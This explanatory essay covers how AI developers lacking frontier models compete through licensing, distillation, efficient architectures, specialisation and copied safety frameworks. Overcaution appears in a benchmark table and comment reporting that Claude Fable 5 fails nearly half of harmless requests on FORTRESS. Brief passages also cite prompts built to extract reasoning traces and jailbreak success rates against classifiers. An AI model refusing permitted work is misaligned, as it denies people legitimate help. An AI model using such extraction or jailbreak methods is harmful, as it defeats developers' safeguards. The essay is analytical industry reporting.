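In 2024 Apple promised a more personal version of its voice assistant, Siri, but didn't deliver it on time. On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced in a joint statement a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026).

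Neither company disclosed the price. Two months earlier, Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) had reported, citing unnamed sources, that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026) traces the often-cited total of $5 billion to one analyst's estimate.

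The agreement apparently lets Apple distil Gemini. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access* relays a report that Apple can run Gemini in its own data centres and train smaller models on Gemini's answers and reasoning traces. Apple's AI vice president, Amar Subramanya, later confirmed that the company had refined four of its five new models "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Apple is therefore paying for the kind of training material that Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of taking. Apple's material is also better, because it can get the reasoning traces without using prompts designed to extract them. If Gemini runs on Apple's machines, Apple may also be able to use the full token probabilities.

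Apple had its own graders compare the new models with their 2025 predecessors on text prompts. The graders preferred the new server model on 64.7% of prompts and the old one on 8.7%. For the small model that runs on phones, the figures were 45.6% and 23.3%. These are large improvements, but only over Apple's earlier models. Apple had also greatly expanded its own training in the meantime, so the results don't show how much Google contributed.

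Even after paying for access, Apple still had to finish its own models and build them into its software, so it didn't begin releasing the new Siri in beta until September, eight months after the announcement.

Apple now depends on Google. It pre-trained the new models on Google's TPU chips. Four of the models are built for Apple's chips and would presumably keep working if the agreement ended, though the terms are secret. But Apple would lose the teacher model for training their successors. The fifth and most capable model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, so a dispute could interrupt the service.

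Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple devices will trust only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved. This is meant to keep users' data from Google, but it does not protect Apple from a price rise or a chip shortage. Apple and Google have not disclosed how much capacity Google has promised (InfoQ, 2026). Apple's finance chief said in November that the new Siri's running costs were still hard to estimate, and the company plans to charge people who exceed a free allowance, according to ifun's *Apple: Siri AI kostet extra*.

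Apple may not intend to keep depending on Google. Free Press Journal's *Apple To Pay $1 Billion Yearly To Google For Custom Gemini Integration*, relaying Bloomberg's report, describes Gemini as a temporary solution until Apple has comparable technology. According to MacRumors' *Apple Explains How Gemini-Powered Siri Will Work* (2026), Tim Cook, then chief executive, told investors that Apple would also continue some of its own work. That work costs extra while the agreement lasts, but without it Apple would have no realistic way to leave. Cohen and Levinthal's argument suggests that Apple also needs this work to make good use of what Google supplies.

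### Inkling's first lessons

Thinking Machines, the American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, took much less from others. It pre-trained its model Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Thinking Machines says it started post-training by fine-tuning the model on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This stage used a small fraction of the computing. Most of the post-training was reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

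Moonshot had released K2.5's weights so that others could "explore, refine, and deploy" the technology, according to its paper *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Thinking Machines could therefore run K2.5 as the teacher on machines of its choice. Thinking Machines' own *Training Data Documentation* mentions synthetic data but doesn't name a teacher, so the announcement is the better source for which model it used.

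The company published these comparisons, which combine its own tests with results reported by others. FORTRESS tests whether a model refuses requests related to weapons and violence, and whether it still answers harmless requests that look similar.

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 87.2% | 87.9% | 92.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only, without tools | 29.7% | 29.4% | 53.3% |
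| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 54.3% | 50.7% | 80.0% |
| FORTRESS, harmful requests | 78.0% | 54.1% | 96.0% |
| FORTRESS, harmless requests | 95.9% | 98.3% | 55.1% |

Inkling roughly matches its teacher on science questions and does somewhat better at repairing software. It also refuses far more of the harmful requests, so a student doesn't have to end up with its teacher's weak safeguards if the developer does its own safety training. Thinking Machines also trained Inkling to answer directly on topics that are often censored, a sensible precaution with a Chinese teacher. (Fable's high score on harmful requests came at a price, since it failed on nearly half of the harmless ones.)

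But Inkling is well behind Fable in capability, and Thinking Machines says Inkling is not the strongest model available. Pre-training a model with 975 billion parameters is also too expensive for most companies. Thinking Machines began collecting data in 2025 and released Inkling in July 2026, so this route took roughly 6 to 18 months.

Thinking Machines also learned from doing the work itself. Its smaller model, Inkling-Small, uses 12 billion parameters per token, compared with Inkling's 41 billion, but scores slightly higher on GPQA Diamond, at 88.3%. The company attributes this to improvements in its pre-training data and recipe. A developer that had only fine-tuned Kimi would have had no pre-training recipe to improve. Inkling-Small does much worse than Inkling on factual questions, at 20.9% against 43.9%, probably because a smaller network can store fewer facts.

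Thinking Machines can keep using the Kimi weights it has downloaded, but it has no guarantee that a better teacher model will be available next year. The venture capital firm Sequoia warns in *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* that Western products built on Chinese models would fall behind if China stopped publishing its best ones. It cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access. Sequoia invests in AI developers and wants American laboratories to sell them training rights, so it has an interest in making the danger sound urgent. Its proposal would give companies with much less money than Apple something like Apple's arrangement.

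If Anthropic is right that Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, Inkling, which learned from Kimi, may also have learned indirectly from Claude. Thinking Machines broke no agreement with Anthropic by using Kimi, but Anthropic may see little difference between that and training on Claude directly.

### Making the same chips go further

DeepSeek had fewer and slower chips than its American rivals, so it worked on model designs that need less memory and computing. It published two of the most influential of these designs in *DeepSeek-V2* and *DeepSeek-V3* (both 2024).

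One reduces the memory a model needs while it writes. To choose the next token, a model uses attention, a calculation that compares the current position with every earlier token. It keeps two lists of numbers for each of those tokens, called a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Attention has many parallel parts, called heads, and each normally has its own keys and values. With DeepSeek-V2's 128 heads and lists of 128 numbers, standard attention would store

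$$2\times128\times128=32{,}768$$

numbers per token in every layer of the network. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead compresses what the model knows about token *t*, written *h*, into a short list *c*, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values:

$$c_t=W_D h_t,\qquad k_t=W_K c_t,\qquad v_t=W_V c_t$$

The *W*s are tables of weights that the model learns in training. The model stores only *c*, which has 512 numbers, and another 64 that record the token's position. That makes 576, about 57 times fewer than 32,768. It doesn't even have to rebuild the old keys, because comparing a query *q* with a key gives

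$$q^{\top}W_K c_t=(W_K^{\top}q)^{\top}c_t$$

so the model can convert the one new query instead of all the old keys.

For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, standard attention would need about 393 gigabytes of memory across DeepSeek-V2's 60 layers, and DeepSeek's version needs about 7. This comparison slightly overstates the savings, since many developers already saved memory by letting several heads share keys and values. With eight shared sets, a model stores 2,048 numbers per token and layer, only about 3.6 times as many as DeepSeek's. But sharing tends to make a model slightly worse, and DeepSeek reported that its method did better than standard attention in its tests.

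The other design, called mixture-of-experts, reduces computing. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so processing a token takes roughly an eighteenth of the computing it would take if the model used every parameter. The saving at equal quality is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters for every token would perform better.

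Routers tend to overuse a few experts, leaving the rest idle and poorly trained. The usual remedy was to penalise uneven use during training, which could make the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek mostly replaced the penalty with an adjustable bonus for each expert. The training procedure lowers the bonus when an expert gets too many tokens and raises it when the expert gets too few. The bonus affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs get.

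DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, but said this excluded earlier research and experiments. A developer that does its own research also has to pay for the designs that fail.

Because DeepSeek published the details, others could use them. Moonshot adopted both designs for Kimi K2. Thinking Machines says that Inkling's mixture-of-experts design "largely follows DeepSeek-V3", with the same number of routed experts and the same kind of adjustable bonus. But Inkling saves memory in attention differently, by limiting how far back five out of every six layers can attend. A team that takes one part of a published design and replaces another has to understand both well enough to test them. Publication also makes cheaper models available to everyone else, including people who want to misuse them.

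Epoch AI doubts that developers with little computing power can catch up through such ideas. It credits DeepSeek with excellent research, but points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which have far more chips. Some inventions also help more at larger scale. And if a developer with few chips publishes an efficient design, one with many can adopt it, which leaves a tenfold difference in computing power unchanged.

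The history of DeepSeek's designs partly supports this, since Google researchers had shown in 2017 that mixture-of-experts layers could work in very large language models. But a list of famous inventions is weak evidence about the role of computing power, because the companies with the most chips also employ many of the best researchers. FlashAttention, a much faster way to calculate attention that became standard across the industry, came mainly from Stanford in 2022.

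A constraint can also lead a developer to a design that the leader has little reason to look for. Apple wanted to run a 20-billion-parameter model on its devices, but their working memory is too small to hold it. Its researchers kept the model in slower storage and loaded between one and four billion parameters at a time. Standard mixture-of-experts models select new experts for every token, which would have been too slow, so Apple's model selects them for each request and updates the selection only occasionally. Apple could use Google's largest models to help train its own, but it could not simply run them on a phone instead.

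### Customers who want to keep their data

A lagging developer may do better by selling to customers the leader serves badly. Cohere, a Canadian company that makes language models, sells mainly to businesses and governments that want to run a model on their own machines or in a private cloud, often because they are not allowed to send their data elsewhere. The leading American developers rarely give customers the weights of their best models, so they can't easily serve these buyers.

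Cohere designed Command A, released in March 2025, to run on two high-end chips. A bank can afford two such chips and may care more about that than about a few extra points on a mathematics test. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Cohere's annualised revenue had reached $100 million, with about 85% of its business coming from private deployments. In February 2026, CNBC reported that Cohere had told investors it ended 2025 with about $240 million in annual recurring revenue.

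These figures come from the company and don't show whether it makes a profit, but they do show that a developer can more than double its sales in under a year without having one of the best models. Despite this growth, Cohere's position depends partly on what other developers do. Its customers could switch to a free open-weight model, so Cohere has to keep them with support, security and software that fits their business. If a leading developer offered private installations of its best model, Cohere could quickly lose many customers.

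Specialising can make safety work easier, because a company that knows its model will answer questions about insurance claims can focus its tests on those questions. A narrow model can still be dangerous if its specialty is finding flaws in software.

Thinking Machines has also chosen to specialise in customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It offers its Inkling model for companies to adapt with their own data.

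### Copying the safety rules

A developer that copies a rival's safety practices gains protection without creating another dangerous system. Rivals have little reason to object to the copying, and some have encouraged it.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of danger, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs, and set out the safeguards Anthropic would need before developing or releasing a model at each level. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under all three, the company tests for particular dangerous abilities and promises stronger protection if it finds them. The details differ. For example, OpenAI rated risks from low to critical and included persuasion, while Google DeepMind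 started with biosecurity, cybersecurity, autonomy and AI research.

Anthropic has said it hoped others would adopt similar policies, and the timing is consistent with other companies copying Anthropic but doesn't prove that they did. The evaluation group now called METR was promoting the same idea in 2023, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit that November. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, and METR later counted 12 that had done so. Governments and outside experts probably did at least as much to spread the practice as any wish to imitate Anthropic.

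Developers relaxed these commitments in a less regular pattern. Anthropic's policy already had a clause about competitors' weaker safeguards in October 2024, and OpenAI added its own version in April 2025. That looks like imitation, though the companies were also under the same commercial pressure. In the same update, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, but five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list.

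When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". There is little public sign that OpenAI or Google DeepMind relaxed anything in response over the following months, and OpenAI tightened its controls in August. So the relaxation has spread less clearly than the frameworks did. Kaplan's explanation suggests why it might spread later, since a company that keeps a restrictive promise after its rivals have abandoned theirs is the only one held back.

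A framework is also much easier to copy than the work behind it. A company can write a similar document in a few weeks, but following it takes skilled people to test for dangerous abilities and managers who will delay a launch when the tests go badly. Technical safeguards are harder to fake. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. In automated tests, the filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, a serious burden for a developer that is short of chips. A developer that releases its weights can't rely on such filters.

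### Good enough for what?

The alternatives to copying compare roughly as follows.

| | Cost | Speed | Dependence | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying access | High, about $1 billion a year in Apple's reported case | Months | On the supplier, for the next model and perhaps for servers | The supplier can set conditions |
| Learning from open weights | Low for the teacher's answers, high if the developer also pre-trains | Months to more than a year | On others continuing to publish | The developer must do its own |
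| Designing differently | Research, including failures | Unpredictable | Low, apart from chips | Cheaper models also reach people who misuse them |
| Specialising | Sales and support | As fast as customers can be won | On the leader's continued neglect | Easier to test for a known use |

All of these alternatives leave a developer behind, at least for a while. Apple can buy only what Google will sell, and Inkling trails Fable by almost 26 points at repairing software. The gap may also grow if, as Epoch AI expects, the leading companies use their best models to speed up their own research. This is a serious objection for a company whose only selling point is having the most capable model.

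Many developers don't need to sell the most capable model. Epoch AI suggests that some may not be racing towards the same thing, and that Chinese companies could compete on price. Apple makes a similar case in Tom's Guide's *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT*. Apple has an obvious motive to say this after falling behind, but its business can do well without the best assistant. It took in $114.5 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, when the new Siri had barely begun to reach customers, and few people would give up their iPhones because another company's assistant was a year ahead. A cybersecurity company has more need to keep up, because the hackers attacking its customers may already be using the better model.
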